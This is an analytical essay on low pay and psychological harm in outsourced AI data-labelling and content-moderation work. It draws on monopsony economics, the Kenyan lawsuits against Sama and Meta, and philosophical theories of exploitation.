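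Accounts from other countries suggest how a surplus of workers keeps pay down. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, told WageIndicator that other employers do not value his experience, which makes it hard for him to leave. Kinyua says that younger workers accept low pay because they do not know what they should be earning. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months observing and interviewing 34 platform workers in Bangladesh, 15 of whom did data annotation. Half of the 34 had no more than a secondary school certificate, and people in poor communities often saw platform work as a prestigious technology job. Some workers took dozens of badly paid tasks to improve their ratings and become more visible to clients. Newcomers may therefore accept pay that experienced workers would refuse, in the hope of getting better work later.

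A surplus of workers also means that each spends more unpaid time waiting for tasks. Alejandra received alerts about new tasks that had disappeared by the time she reached her computer. A platform that pays only for finished tasks loses nothing when people wait, so it has little reason to stop recruiting once it has enough workers.

Routine pay has stayed low despite the recent growth in demand, which suggests that new workers are still easy to find. The consultancy Grand View Research, cited by Dawn, valued the data-labelling market at $3.8 billion in 2024 and expected it to exceed $17 billion within five years. But a lack of other jobs is not enough to make pay low. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people doing advanced AI training include laid-off professionals and recent graduates who face a very poor job market. They can still earn many times the routine rate,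 presumably because far fewer people can do their tasks.

### Competition between countries

Anyone with a suitable device and an internet connection can draw boxes around cars in a photograph, so a client who finds Kenyan workers too expensive may look for cheaper ones elsewhere. Fairwork describes a "race to the bottom" in which platforms are under pressure not to improve conditions and workers accept lower fees. An Australian who uses Fiverr told Fairwork that her main problem was "high competition driving down rates".

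The same task often pays different amounts in different countries, though it would pay about the same everywhere if all workers competed on equal terms. Dias found a project that paid people $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil, and $7 in India, Mexico and the Philippines for ten photos and ten short videos of their identity documents. This example is limited evidence about competition, because an Indian worker cannot supply an American driving licence. The client needed people in each country and could offer each group a different price, perhaps close to the least that enough people there would accept.

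Pay also varies with the kind of language that workers speak. Mushro reports that recordings of Spanish from Spain can earn more than three times as much as recordings from Latin America, because customers prefer them. Some of the Bangladeshi workers whom Rahman and Sultana studied pretended to be in the United States, using borrowed identity documents and software that hid their location. They probably took that risk because clients treat workers differently depending on their country.

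International competition therefore probably lowers pay most for tasks that require no particular language, document or location. Even for these tasks, it works mainly as a threat, since a client can keep Kenyan prices down without moving the work to Venezuela, as long as the vendor knows that it could. Competition alone would also push pay in rich countries down towards the level in poor ones, but according to Dawn, data workers in the United States and Europe are still normally paid much more.

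### Terms set by large buyers

In research for SOMO published in March 2026, Silva puts more of the blame on clients. Vendors need the large technology companies more than the companies need any one vendor, so the companies can, in SOMO's words, "shop around for the 'best deal'". A vendor that agrees to a lower price can accept a smaller profit, but it can also cut pay, raise quotas or stop paying for training.

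According to Dias, Google stopped working with Appen after American data workers asked for a rise from $10 to $14 an hour. The timing does not prove that the request caused the decision. But other vendors will have noticed it, and a manager who fears losing so large a client has a strong reason to refuse a pay rise, even if the client never mentions wages.

Clients also influence how much unpaid time workers spend and how secure their income is. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes Katya, a writer who believed she had lost her previous work because of ChatGPT. A recruiter advertised writing work from $45 an hour, which turned out to be for the expert marketplace Mercor. She installed monitoring software and joined several hundred people writing questions and model answers for a client whose name she never learned. Two days later the project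 paused, and within days a supervisor announced that it was over. Mercor's next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an induction meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Her hourly rate was good, but she could not count on the work lasting long enough for her to rent a flat.

The best way to show that clients' terms lower wages would be to compare what the client pays for an hour of work with what the worker receives, but confidentiality agreements make this difficult for outsiders. Kinyua makes a rough comparison, saying that people who work directly for Meta tend to be well paid while outsourced workers earn very little. But Meta's own employees may do different jobs, so outsourcing may not explain the whole difference.

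Price pressure on vendors may not depend on large buyers. Data labelling has so many vendors that even a modest client could make several of them compete on price. SOMO's evidence is strongest on the insecurity of vendors and weaker on how much of the price pressure reaches workers. A good deal of it probably does, because labour is a large part of what a data-work vendor sells.

### Monopsony

Monopsony is the power of a buyer of labour to pay less than it would have to under competition. It differs from a surplus of workers because it depends on how workers respond when one buyer changes its pay. In a perfectly competitive market, a firm that paid slightly less than its rivals would lose all its workers. A firm with monopsony power would lose only some of them, and might still profit from paying less.

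Suppose a firm employs ten people at $2 an hour and can attract an eleventh only by offering $2.20. If it pays everyone the same, hiring the eleventh raises its hourly wage bill from $20 to $24.20, so it will hire that person only if their work is worth at least $4.20 an hour. The elasticity of labour supply to the firm (e) is the percentage increase in workers divided by the percentage increase in pay. Here both are 10 per cent, so e is 1.

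The general result follows from the firm's profit. Let v be the value of a worker's output in an hour, w the wage and L(w) the number of people who will work for that wage. Profit is (v − w) × L(w). A small wage rise gains the firm v − w on each new worker but costs it the amount of the rise on everyone it already employs. Profit is highest where the two effects cancel out, which happens when (v − w) / w = 1 / e. Rearranged, this gives the markdown formula:

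w = v × e / (1 + e)

The wage is half the value of the worker's output when e = 1 and 80 per cent when e = 4. It approaches the full value as e grows.

*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to measure e for online data work. Dube and colleagues reanalysed five earlier experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk in which researchers had randomly varied pay, usually for other purposes. Three of these used a method they called a "honeypot". The experimenters posted a simple task and asked the workers who did it whether they wanted to hear about future work. They randomly divided those who said yes into groups, then posted a new task and showed each group only its own pay rate.

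In one of these experiments, 1,800 workers were offered three, four or five cents to judge whether a product review was positive. Of the 600 people in each group, 357 accepted at three cents, 351 at four and 371 at five. Raising the pay by two thirds, from three cents to five, brought in about 4 per cent more workers. In another experiment, where the task was to think of uses for a brick, 69 per cent accepted for 25 cents and 52 per cent accepted for no pay.

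Across the three honeypot experiments, e was about 0.06. The other two experiments offered people extra work after a first task. The average across all five, giving more weight to the more precise results, was 0.14. Dube and colleagues also examined more than 600,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 to see whether better-paid ones filled faster. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, they estimated e at about 0.08. They calculated that workers would receive less than 20 per cent of the value of their output if buyers fully used their power.

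That last figure is a model's prediction, since nobody measured what the work was worth to the buyers. The experiments also involved small payments for short tasks and took place years before ChatGPT. Someone who will do a short task about bricks for no pay may still leave a platform for good if it halves its pay. Over months, as workers learn which clients pay well, e is probably higher than in a single experiment. The results are good evidence that individual buyers on Mechanical Turk had considerable power over pay in the 2010s, but not a basis for calculating how much today's data workers are losing.

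Dube and colleagues suggest that Mechanical Turk had less competition than its many buyers would lead one to expect because workers differ in which tasks they enjoy and find it hard to compare them. The site could not sort tasks by real hourly pay, because that depends on how long a task takes and whether the buyer will accept the result. The number of buyers can also overstate competition, since an earlier study that Dube and colleagues cite found that 10 per cent of the site's buyers posted more than 98 per cent of the tasks.

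More recent data suggest that comparison is still difficult. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covers jobs that platforms advertised to people in the United States in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. In a typical category of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times the rate of the lowest-paying. For law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. If workers could move freely to the best offer, similar jobs should not differ so much in pay. But the categories are broad, and a well-paid role may require years of experience or have few vacancies, so not all of this gap is a sign of monopsony.

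### Do the large AI companies have buying power over workers?

The critics' two claims would be closely linked if the companies that dominate AI also controlled the market for data work. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have paid data firms billions of dollars in recent years. A few customers therefore account for much of the demand, at least for the work that turns raw models into assistants.

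In 2025 Meta, one of these customers, paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI, a major supplier, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Rivals feared that Meta would learn about their plans from the data they ordered. R&D World, which describes the stake as non-voting, reports that Google ended an arrangement with Scale worth $200 million a year. OpenAI's finance chief at first said that her company would keep working with Scale. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that within days OpenAI confirmed it was ending the relationship. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had already been reducing its orders, that Scale had supplied only a small part of its data, and that it needed more specialised expertise. OpenAI had turned increasingly to newer firms such as Mercor.

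*How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) similarly describes Meta's rivals moving to other data companies. Meta's stake in Scale did not give Meta control over the supply of data workers, because its competitors could quickly buy the same kind of labour elsewhere. In December 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scale had laid off dozens of people from the team serving leading AI developers. Faisal names OpenAI and Google among those developers, so Meta's rivals may not have stopped using Scale entirely.

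The episode supports SOMO's claim that AI companies have power over vendors, since two large customers could leave Scale with little apparent harm to themselves. Power over workers is a separate matter. Dawn describes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms and earns between five and 25 cents a task. If a client left one platform, she could still look for work on the other four. But if the same few companies supply most of the orders on all five, she has fewer alternatives than the number of platforms suggests. A worker who has spent months building a rating on one platform may also have to start again when moving to another.

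Competition between AI companies has raised pay at the top of the market. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour. Scale's subsidiary Outlier has advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, in Malay or in writing code with Spanish-language instructions. Workers will earn less than these advertised rates after waiting and cancelled projects, as Katya discovered. Even so, companies that could dictate pay to everyone would not need to offer $400 an hour. Lawyers and programmers usually have other clients, so a company that underpaid them would soon lose them.

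The level of pay alone does not show whether an employer has monopsony power. If a lawyer's hour were worth $800 to an AI company and e were 1, a company with monopsony power would still offer $400. If an hour of routine labelling added only $2 to a developer's income, even a perfectly competitive market would pay $2 for it. Identifying monopsony requires knowing either the value of the work or how workers respond to a change in pay, and public evidence on both is scarce for the outsourcing firms and platforms that supply today's AI companies.

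A large supply of workers probably explains most of the difference between routine and expert pay. Buyers' power over vendors and the difficulty of comparing tasks probably lower routine pay further, but nobody has measured well by how much. If low pay comes only from a surplus of workers, forcing the rate up will lead clients to buy less work. If it comes partly from monopsony, where buyers have the power to hold wages down, a moderate rise could leave employment unchanged or even increase it, because a firm that must pay everyone the higher wage can no longer lower wages by hiring fewer people. This assumes that the work stays where it is, and clients who can send it to another country may do so if pay rises.

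## How harmful content affects workers, and who is held responsible

The case for calling data work exploitative includes exposure to harmful content as well as low pay. Some data workers spend their shifts reading or watching violent and sexual material, and many of them say it has damaged their mental health. Those who try to hold somebody responsible often find that the company whose material they handled was not their legal employer.

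Most of the evidence concerns social media moderation, which people often conflate with work on generative AI. A Facebook moderator decides whether a post may stay up, whereas a worker for an AI developer labels similar material to train a safety filter or checks a model's answers. The two jobs can involve the same material, targets and even employer, so findings about one are relevant to the other. But a Facebook moderator's diagnosis is only indirect evidence about people who helped build a chatbot.

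### From task to injury

*In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes an Ethiopian, identified as Wabe, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. He had 60 to 70 seconds to judge each photo or video. In January 2022 he opened a livestream from the war in Ethiopia and saw the killing of people he had grown up with. He asked for a five-minute break, and his supervisor refused. Over the next year he watched recordings of people being beheaded and burned alive. He told Hellerstein that he had thought about suicide.

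Psychiatrists accept that such material can harm people who see it only on a screen. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, normally excludes images in the media as a cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), unless people see them as part of their job. GIZ also lists depression, panic attacks, insomnia, emotional numbness and chronic fatigue among the problems moderators report.

Speed and accuracy targets make it harder for moderators to look away from harmful content. At Wabe's pace, a moderator who took no breaks would judge between 411 and 480 items in an eight-hour shift. GIZ reports that employers often demand 98 or 99 per cent accuracy. At 99 per cent, that moderator could make only four mistakes in the shift. These figures come from different workplaces, so few people may face exactly this combination.

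Workers who miss a target can lose much of their pay. Equidem, the labour-rights organisation that supplies many of GIZ's figures on penalties, found that bonuses made up 50 to 70 per cent of some workers' total pay. Someone who normally earned $300 a month would be left with $90 to $150 after losing the whole bonus. In the Philippines, some employers cancel an entire team's days off when one member misses a target. This gives colleagues who might have comforted a distressed worker a reason to push that person to keep going.

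In Nairobi, software does much of this scoring. The former moderators in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) describe systems that record tasks per hour, decision speed, errors and idle time. Managers use the scores to decide on shifts, bonuses and contract renewals. Aman, a moderator from the Ethiopian region of Tigray, had to review footage of the war there. He often could not tell hate speech from news reporting, but he had to give a quick yes or no, and the system treated hard decisions like easy ones. His team's scores fell, and so did their bonuses. Workers can therefore lose money for pausing to recover or thinking longer about a difficult clip.

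Other moderators told AlgorithmWatch that the firm put them "on the bench", suspending them without pay, sometimes for months, while expecting them to remain available. One was never called back. This harm is financial rather than a result of what they had watched, though money worries may well make recovery harder.

AlgorithmWatch gathered these accounts through direct contacts and a survey shared in Telegram and WhatsApp groups. It does not say how many people responded or give any percentages, and it describes the employer of two of the moderators only as a major American outsourcing firm. The article explains how a scoring system can put pressure on people who review disturbing material, but readers cannot tell from it how many Kenyan moderators work under such a system.

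Secrecy agreements stop workers from coping by talking to others. According to GIZ, workers feel unable to describe what they have seen to friends, relatives or even therapists, who may need the details to help. Participants in GIZ's discussion on Africa said managers often interpret these agreements as forbidding colleagues from discussing their distress with each other. Even an unenforceable agreement can have this effect if the worker believes it is binding and fears dismissal.

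Employers offer psychological support, but workers may not be able to use it. Experts told GIZ that in Indonesia, wellbeing breaks count against workers' productivity or have to be made up in unpaid overtime. They described the group counselling there as generic. In Kenya, some workers avoid counselling because they fear losing their jobs if they admit to being unwell. A company can therefore truthfully say it provides counsellors even when its targets discourage workers from seeing them.

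GIZ based its findings on 38 expert interviews, three online discussions and published research. The 21 experts who agreed to be named include academics, union organisers and campaigners, but nobody from a large outsourcing firm or AI developer. Accounts from Africa and Southeast Asia agree closely enough to make this chain of causes plausible. But GIZ did not survey workers, so its report does not estimate how many become ill.

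GIZ also argues that the harm to workers comes from how companies organise the work and is not inherent in it. If so, longer breaks, lower targets and confidential counselling would prevent most of the harm. If the material causes most of the harm, only reducing exposure to it would help. Researchers could test this by assessing new recruits, assigning them similar material under different targets and assessing them again later. Neither GIZ nor AlgorithmWatch had evidence of that kind.

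### Sama's work for OpenAI

Sama has done three kinds of work in Nairobi that are easily confused.

| Client and period | Task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2019 to 2023 | Reviewing Facebook posts | Enforcing a social network's rules |
| OpenAI, 2021 to 2022 | Labelling toxic text | Training a safety filter |
| Meta, until 2026 | Labelling footage from smart glasses | Teaching AI to interpret what a camera sees |

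The lawsuits and diagnoses that critics cite mostly concern Facebook moderation. The work for OpenAI is most closely connected to the chatbots that schools use, but there is much less evidence about how it affected workers.

OpenAI hired Sama in late 2021 to label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hatred. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. GIZ compares this with around $15 an hour for contractors in the United States who did similar work for OpenAI. The comparison does not adjust for living costs, which are lower in Nairobi.

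According to Time, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, and workers received between 11 and 16 per cent of that. Prices in such contracts are rarely public. Sama replied that the price also had to cover premises, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders, and that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. Even on Sama's figures, the best-paid workers took home only about 30 per cent of the price.

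The workers and Sama also disagreed about the workload. Workers told Time they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama put the number at 70, which allows nearly eight minutes each. All four workers Time interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and that the pressure to work faster left little time for counselling. Sama said workers could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time.

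OpenAI told Time that it took the mental health of its contractors' workers seriously, had set no productivity targets and had left pay and counselling to Sama. If so, OpenAI chose the material and agreed the price, while Sama decided how fast workers read it and how much of the money they received. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. Four interviews are too few to show how many of the roughly three dozen workers suffered lasting harm, and there appears to be no clinical study of them.

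### The Facebook moderators go to court

Sama recruited Daniel Motaung from South Africa in 2019. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit* cites legal filings which claim that Sama's advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants about disturbing material. Motaung was later diagnosed with PTSD, severe depression and anxiety, and his epilepsy returned. Sama dismissed him soon after he tried to form a union, and says it did so because he had bullied and coerced his colleagues.

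Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He accuses them of forced labour, human trafficking and violating constitutional rights, including fair pay, dignity and freedom of association. He wants compensation for current and former Sama workers, and an order giving outsourced moderators the same health care and pay scale as Meta's employees. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing". Meta argued that it "was not and has never been his employer", and that a Kenyan court could not try a company not registered in Kenya.

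Outsourcing makes this defence possible. Sama hired the moderators and paid their wages, but Meta wrote the rules they applied. Motaung's lawyers add that Sama's staff used Facebook's internal systems and worked closely with its employees, while Meta's software tracked their screen time and movements. Workers who sue only Sama are suing a company that cannot change Facebook's rules and may have had little say over the pace of work. To hold Meta responsible, they must first establish that it had any obligation to them, which Motaung's lawyers try to do by arguing that Sama acted as Meta's agent.

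The second case began in March 2023, after Sama decided to give up its Facebook moderation contract and another outsourcing firm, Majorel, took it over. Forty-three moderators sued at first, and the number later rose to about 185. They say that Sama dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel refused to hire anyone who had worked for Sama. They also allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that they want $1.6 billion in compensation, or more than $8 million each.

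The main rulings so far concern where the moderators may sue. In February 2023 the Employment and Labour Relations Court allowed Motaung's case against Meta to go ahead in Kenya. His lawyers had pointed out that Meta offers its products there and earns advertising revenue from them. In April the court reached the same conclusion about the larger group's case. Meta appealed both rulings and lost in September 2024. The decisions require Meta to answer the claims in a Kenyan court, but they do not establish that it did anything wrong.

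In June 2023 Judge Byrum Ongaya went further, ruling that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer", in the words of Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023). Foxglove, a British campaign group, supports the claimants. The ruling was interim, meant to protect the moderators until a trial. Ongaya barred Sama from making them redundant and ordered proper medical and psychiatric care.

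The Court of Appeal lifted those orders in September 2024. Muthoni (2024) reports in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* that the judges thought it unfair to have issued them before hearing Sama and Meta, and objected that the order protecting the jobs had no end date. NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* also reports that the judges set aside the orders on working conditions. The phrase "true employer" therefore comes from an interim ruling whose orders no longer apply. Whether Meta was legally the moderators' employer is a question for the trial.

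A judge sent the parties to mediation in August 2023, but the talks collapsed in October. Hellerstein reports that the moderators' lawyers accused Meta of scuttling the talks and ignoring requests for mental health care and compensation. The German broadcaster DW (2023) reports that the moderators had rejected an offer as too low. In December another judge, Mathews Nduma Nderi, found that Meta was not in contempt of court for failing to pay dozens of laid-off moderators.

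The most substantial medical evidence comes from the second case. In December 2024, the moderators' lawyers filed assessments of 144 moderators by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. He found that 81 per cent had severe or extremely severe PTSD symptoms. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* reports this figure but wrongly credits it to a 2022 Time investigation.

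That is about 117 people. Even if none of the claimants Kanyanya did not assess had such symptoms, the rate among all 185 would be about 63 per cent, many times the rate expected in the general population. But people who are ill have more reason to join a lawsuit, so the rate among all of Sama's moderators was probably lower. A diagnosis also doesn't show what caused the illness. Some of the moderators were refugees, and Wabe had been tortured and imprisoned in Ethiopia before he came to Kenya. The court will have to decide how much of the harm came from the job. Earlier trauma would not necessarily excuse an employer, since it may make people more vulnerable to footage of a war in their home country.

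Similar disputes have arisen outside Kenya. GIZ reports that about 150 moderators in Ghana who worked for Meta's contractors, including Majorel, have made claims about graphic content, poor psychological support and unfair dismissal.

### The smart-glasses footage

Sama later said that it regretted taking on Facebook moderation, and turned to data annotation, which it described as less harmful. In late February 2026, two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, published an investigation with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa that cast doubt on this description. Sama's annotators were labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which have a built-in camera and AI assistant, so that Meta's AI could learn to interpret what the camera records. They told the journalists they had seen people undressing, having sex and using the toilet, as well as bank details.

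The Next Web reports that nobody had anonymised the footage and that annotators who refused to label it risked losing their jobs. They had no way to report clips they thought had been filmed without consent. The annotators called the experience distressing, but these are workers' accounts, not diagnoses. The case shows that annotation is not always milder than moderation, because its effects depend on where the data comes from. This work is also closer to generative AI than Facebook moderation is, since the glasses send users' questions and pictures to Meta's AI assistant.

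Regulators looked into the privacy of the people in the footage. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office wrote to Meta in early March to ask how it handled the recordings. According to the Kenyan news site HapaKenya, Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner confirmed on 31 March that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative, and more than 150 organisations signed a letter supporting it. No outcome had been reported by early December 2026. In the United States, a law firm sued Meta on behalf of consumers, alleging it had falsely advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy". None of these proceedings would directly compensate an annotator for distress or a lost job.

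Meta ended the contract less than two months after the Swedish reports appeared. On 16 April, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi, most of whom had worked on the contract. They received six days' notice, according to The Next Web. Sama said it was following Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which governs redundancies, and TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that the company promised counselling and help with the transition. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama had tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi.

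Meta, Sama and the workers' advocates explain the decision differently. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, but would not say which ones. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and that nobody had told it of any failure. Its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, attributed the change to the way client programmes evolve. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement believes Meta was punishing workers for speaking to journalists, and that the standards were "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to that accusation. HapaKenya suggests that Meta may have wanted to distance itself from the site under investigation.

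The timing makes it likely that the Swedish reports had something to do with the decision, but it does not establish the motive. Meta may have concluded that it could no longer trust Sama with private footage after Sama's staff described that footage to reporters. Workers would find that hard to distinguish from retaliation. A written warning from before February would support Meta's explanation, but Sama denies receiving one. Sama has its own reason to deny any failure, because it needs to keep its other clients.

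Whatever the motive, the contract meant that Meta did not have to follow Kenyan redundancy law or answer any claim of unfair dismissal, as it would have if it had employed the annotators itself. Meta only had to end its agreement with Sama, which then dealt with the notices, the counselling and the public criticism.

### The position at the end of 2026

The labour court was due to rule in both moderators' cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). On 27 April, Ground News' *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026) summarised a report that the court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators. The summary does not specify what the court decided. The ruling could have been on a procedural point, so the summary does not show that Meta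 or Sama has been held liable. In mid-November, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) still described a legal fight over whether Meta can avoid responsibility for the welfare of people it never formally employed. No clear report of a final judgment against either company had appeared by early December.

Thirty former moderators have since sued for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not comply. Nabiswa writes in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative. All of these claims are still allegations. In November, the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation,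 called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

Meta was also back in the High Court that month in a separate case, in which two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, accuse it of amplifying hatred during the Tigray war. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the court accepted the case because Facebook's posts were being reviewed at a centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed it. The case shows that outsourcing work to a country can expose a company to that country's courts, even when the dispute is not about the workers. On 12 November, the court was due to hear arguments about new evidence.

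Kenya's politicians may limit that exposure for claims brought by workers. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* ("Opaque deals between Nairobi and big tech"), report that President William Ruto told Sama's representatives in December 2024 that nobody would be able to take them to court again. But the amendments that parliament approved in August 2026 require outsourcing firms such as Sama to answer workers' claims, even when another company benefits from the work. Otieno and colleagues conclude that this in effect frees Meta, and any other company that outsources to Kenya, from legal responsibility. Future moderators could then sue the outsourcing firm in Kenya, but it would have less money than the company that hired it and less control over the material they had to watch.

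## Whether the work counts as exploitation

A court can decide whether Sama or Meta broke Kenyan law, but calling data work exploitative is a moral claim, because an employer can obey every law and still treat workers unfairly. Waelen and Deranty (2026) complain in *Making AI work*, published in *Constellations*, that many writers describe AI labour as precarious or exploitative but few explain in any depth when and why such conditions are unjust. Klenk (2025) provides an example of this gap in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, where his passage on exploitation discusses writers and artists whose work ends up in training data, but not the people paid to label data and rank answers.

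Several philosophical theories could fill this gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), most philosophers agree that exploitation involves taking unfair advantage of someone but disagree about what makes the advantage unfair.

Three imaginary contracts help compare the theories. In the low-pay contract, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi pays $1.50 an hour for labelling images. This is above the local minimum for similar jobs but below a living wage, assumed here to be $2.50. The worker knows what the job involves, is paid for every hour and is free to leave. In the rejected-work contract, a client on a platform may refuse finished tasks without giving a reason, keep the labels and pay nothing. In the hidden-content contract, a firm advertises for call-centre agents and then gives its recruits violent footage to review.

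### Marx and unpaid labour

Karl Marx held that capitalists exploit workers by paying them less than the full value of what they produce, and that workers accept this because they own no factories or machines and would otherwise starve. He divided the working day into two parts. In one, workers produce enough to cover their wages, and in the other they produce "surplus value", which the employer keeps.

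Suppose the worker on the low-pay contract earns $12 in an eight-hour day. The firm uses up another $12 of equipment and electricity and sells the day's labels for $36. If we treat these prices as values, the surplus is $12. Marx's rate of exploitation is the surplus divided by wages, here 100 per cent, so the worker spends four of the eight hours producing the surplus. His rate of profit divides the surplus by all the firm's costs, which gives 50 per cent.

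A data-work contract therefore counts as exploitation whenever the firm profits from the labour of someone who has to sell it to live. The low-pay contract meets this test, but a contract at $20 an hour might too, as might the job of a salaried engineer at the AI company. Most critics of data work mean something much narrower. The calculation also gives no special reason to object to hidden footage, since reviewing a beheading can yield the same surplus as drawing boxes around cars.

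Marx relied on the theory that labour is the source of all economic value, which economists have largely abandoned. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that the charge of exploitation does not need this theory, because even if workers do not create value, they create the products that have value, and the employer takes part of that value. This fits data work well enough, since developers buy labels and rankings because they are useful. But financial need can't explain every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone with a secure income may still receive an unfair wage, and nearly half of the Egyptian platform workers surveyed by Raymond and colleagues had another job. A researcher at the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project on data workers' labour struggles, has both defended and questioned the use of an explicitly Marxist framework.

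### A fair price

The economists Arthur Pigou and Joan Robinson defined exploitation more narrowly, as paying workers less than the value of what they add to the firm's output. Monopsony creates this gap between pay and contribution. The gap would disappear in a perfectly competitive market, so there would be no exploitation by this definition.

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped much of the later debate, also defined a fair price by reference to competition, as what people would pay in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. If a hiker is dying of thirst in the desert and a passer-by demands $1,000 for a bottle of water, the passer-by is exploiting the hiker, even though the water saves the hiker's life. In the seventeenth century, John Locke similarly thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in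 a town near famine, because that was the market price there, but could not fairly charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100.

By this standard, the low-pay contract is exploitative only if $1.50 an hour is below the competitive rate. If so many people want the job that even dozens of rival firms would pay no more, the wage is fair, even though it is below the living wage of $2.50. If competition would raise the wage to $2, the firm is unfairly keeping 50 cents an hour. Whether the contract is exploitative therefore depends on how much of the low pay comes from a surplus of workers and how much from buyers' power to hold wages down, which nobody has measured well.

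Another possible test is whether the two sides divide the gains equally, but an unequal split cannot be what makes every case of exploitation wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a worker adds $10 an hour to an employer's income, could survive on $2 and receives $3. The employer keeps $7 of the $8 gain, which looks unfair. But a hiker who values staying alive at $1 million gets 99.9 per cent of the gain from the $1,000 bottle of water, so under this test the hiker would be the exploiter.

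### Needs, respect and domination

Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue that respect requires us to help the people we deal with when their basic needs are unmet, and that an exploiter instead treats those needs as a chance to profit. If a living wage roughly covers basic needs, the low-pay contract clearly counts as exploitation.

This account is harder to apply to short jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of buying one apple, where it is unclear how much the buyer would have to pay to meet the seller's needs. Platform work raises the same problem. The Egyptian workers averaged 12.3 hours a week, and no realistic rate would let them live on that. A client could pay an hourly rate that would be enough in a full-time job, which is the approach behind WageIndicator's Living Tariff, but many workers would still earn too little to live on.

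Nicholas Vrousalis regards exploitation as a form of domination in which one person grows richer by getting another to treat the first person's power as a reason to obey. This can happen even at a fair price. The low-pay contract would be exploitative if, for example, the worker accepted a punishing quota because the firm could refuse to renew a three-month contract and the worker had no other job to go to. A worker with several similar offers could earn the same $1.50 without being in the firm's power. Richard Arneson objects that a sandwich seller also profits from a customer's hunger, but does nothing wrong by charging a normal price. Power seems to matter morally only when someone uses it to obtain something unfair.

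Ordinary usage may combine the two ideas. In *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, Ferguson reports a study in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes. In his own philosophical work, he adds that exploiters must believe, or ought to have believed, that their gains wrong the other person. This condition helps in judging the companies at the top of a contracting chain. An AI developer that leaves wages to its vendor may not know what the workers receive, but after years of published investigations it has little excuse for not asking.

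### Wrongs in the background

In structural accounts of exploitation, the wrong lies in the institutions that shape people's choices. Under John Roemer's test, capitalists exploit a group if leaving with an equal share of society's property would make the group better off and the rest of society worse off, and if the rest now dominate the group. Data workers in poor countries would probably count as exploited under this test, but so would most other poor workers.

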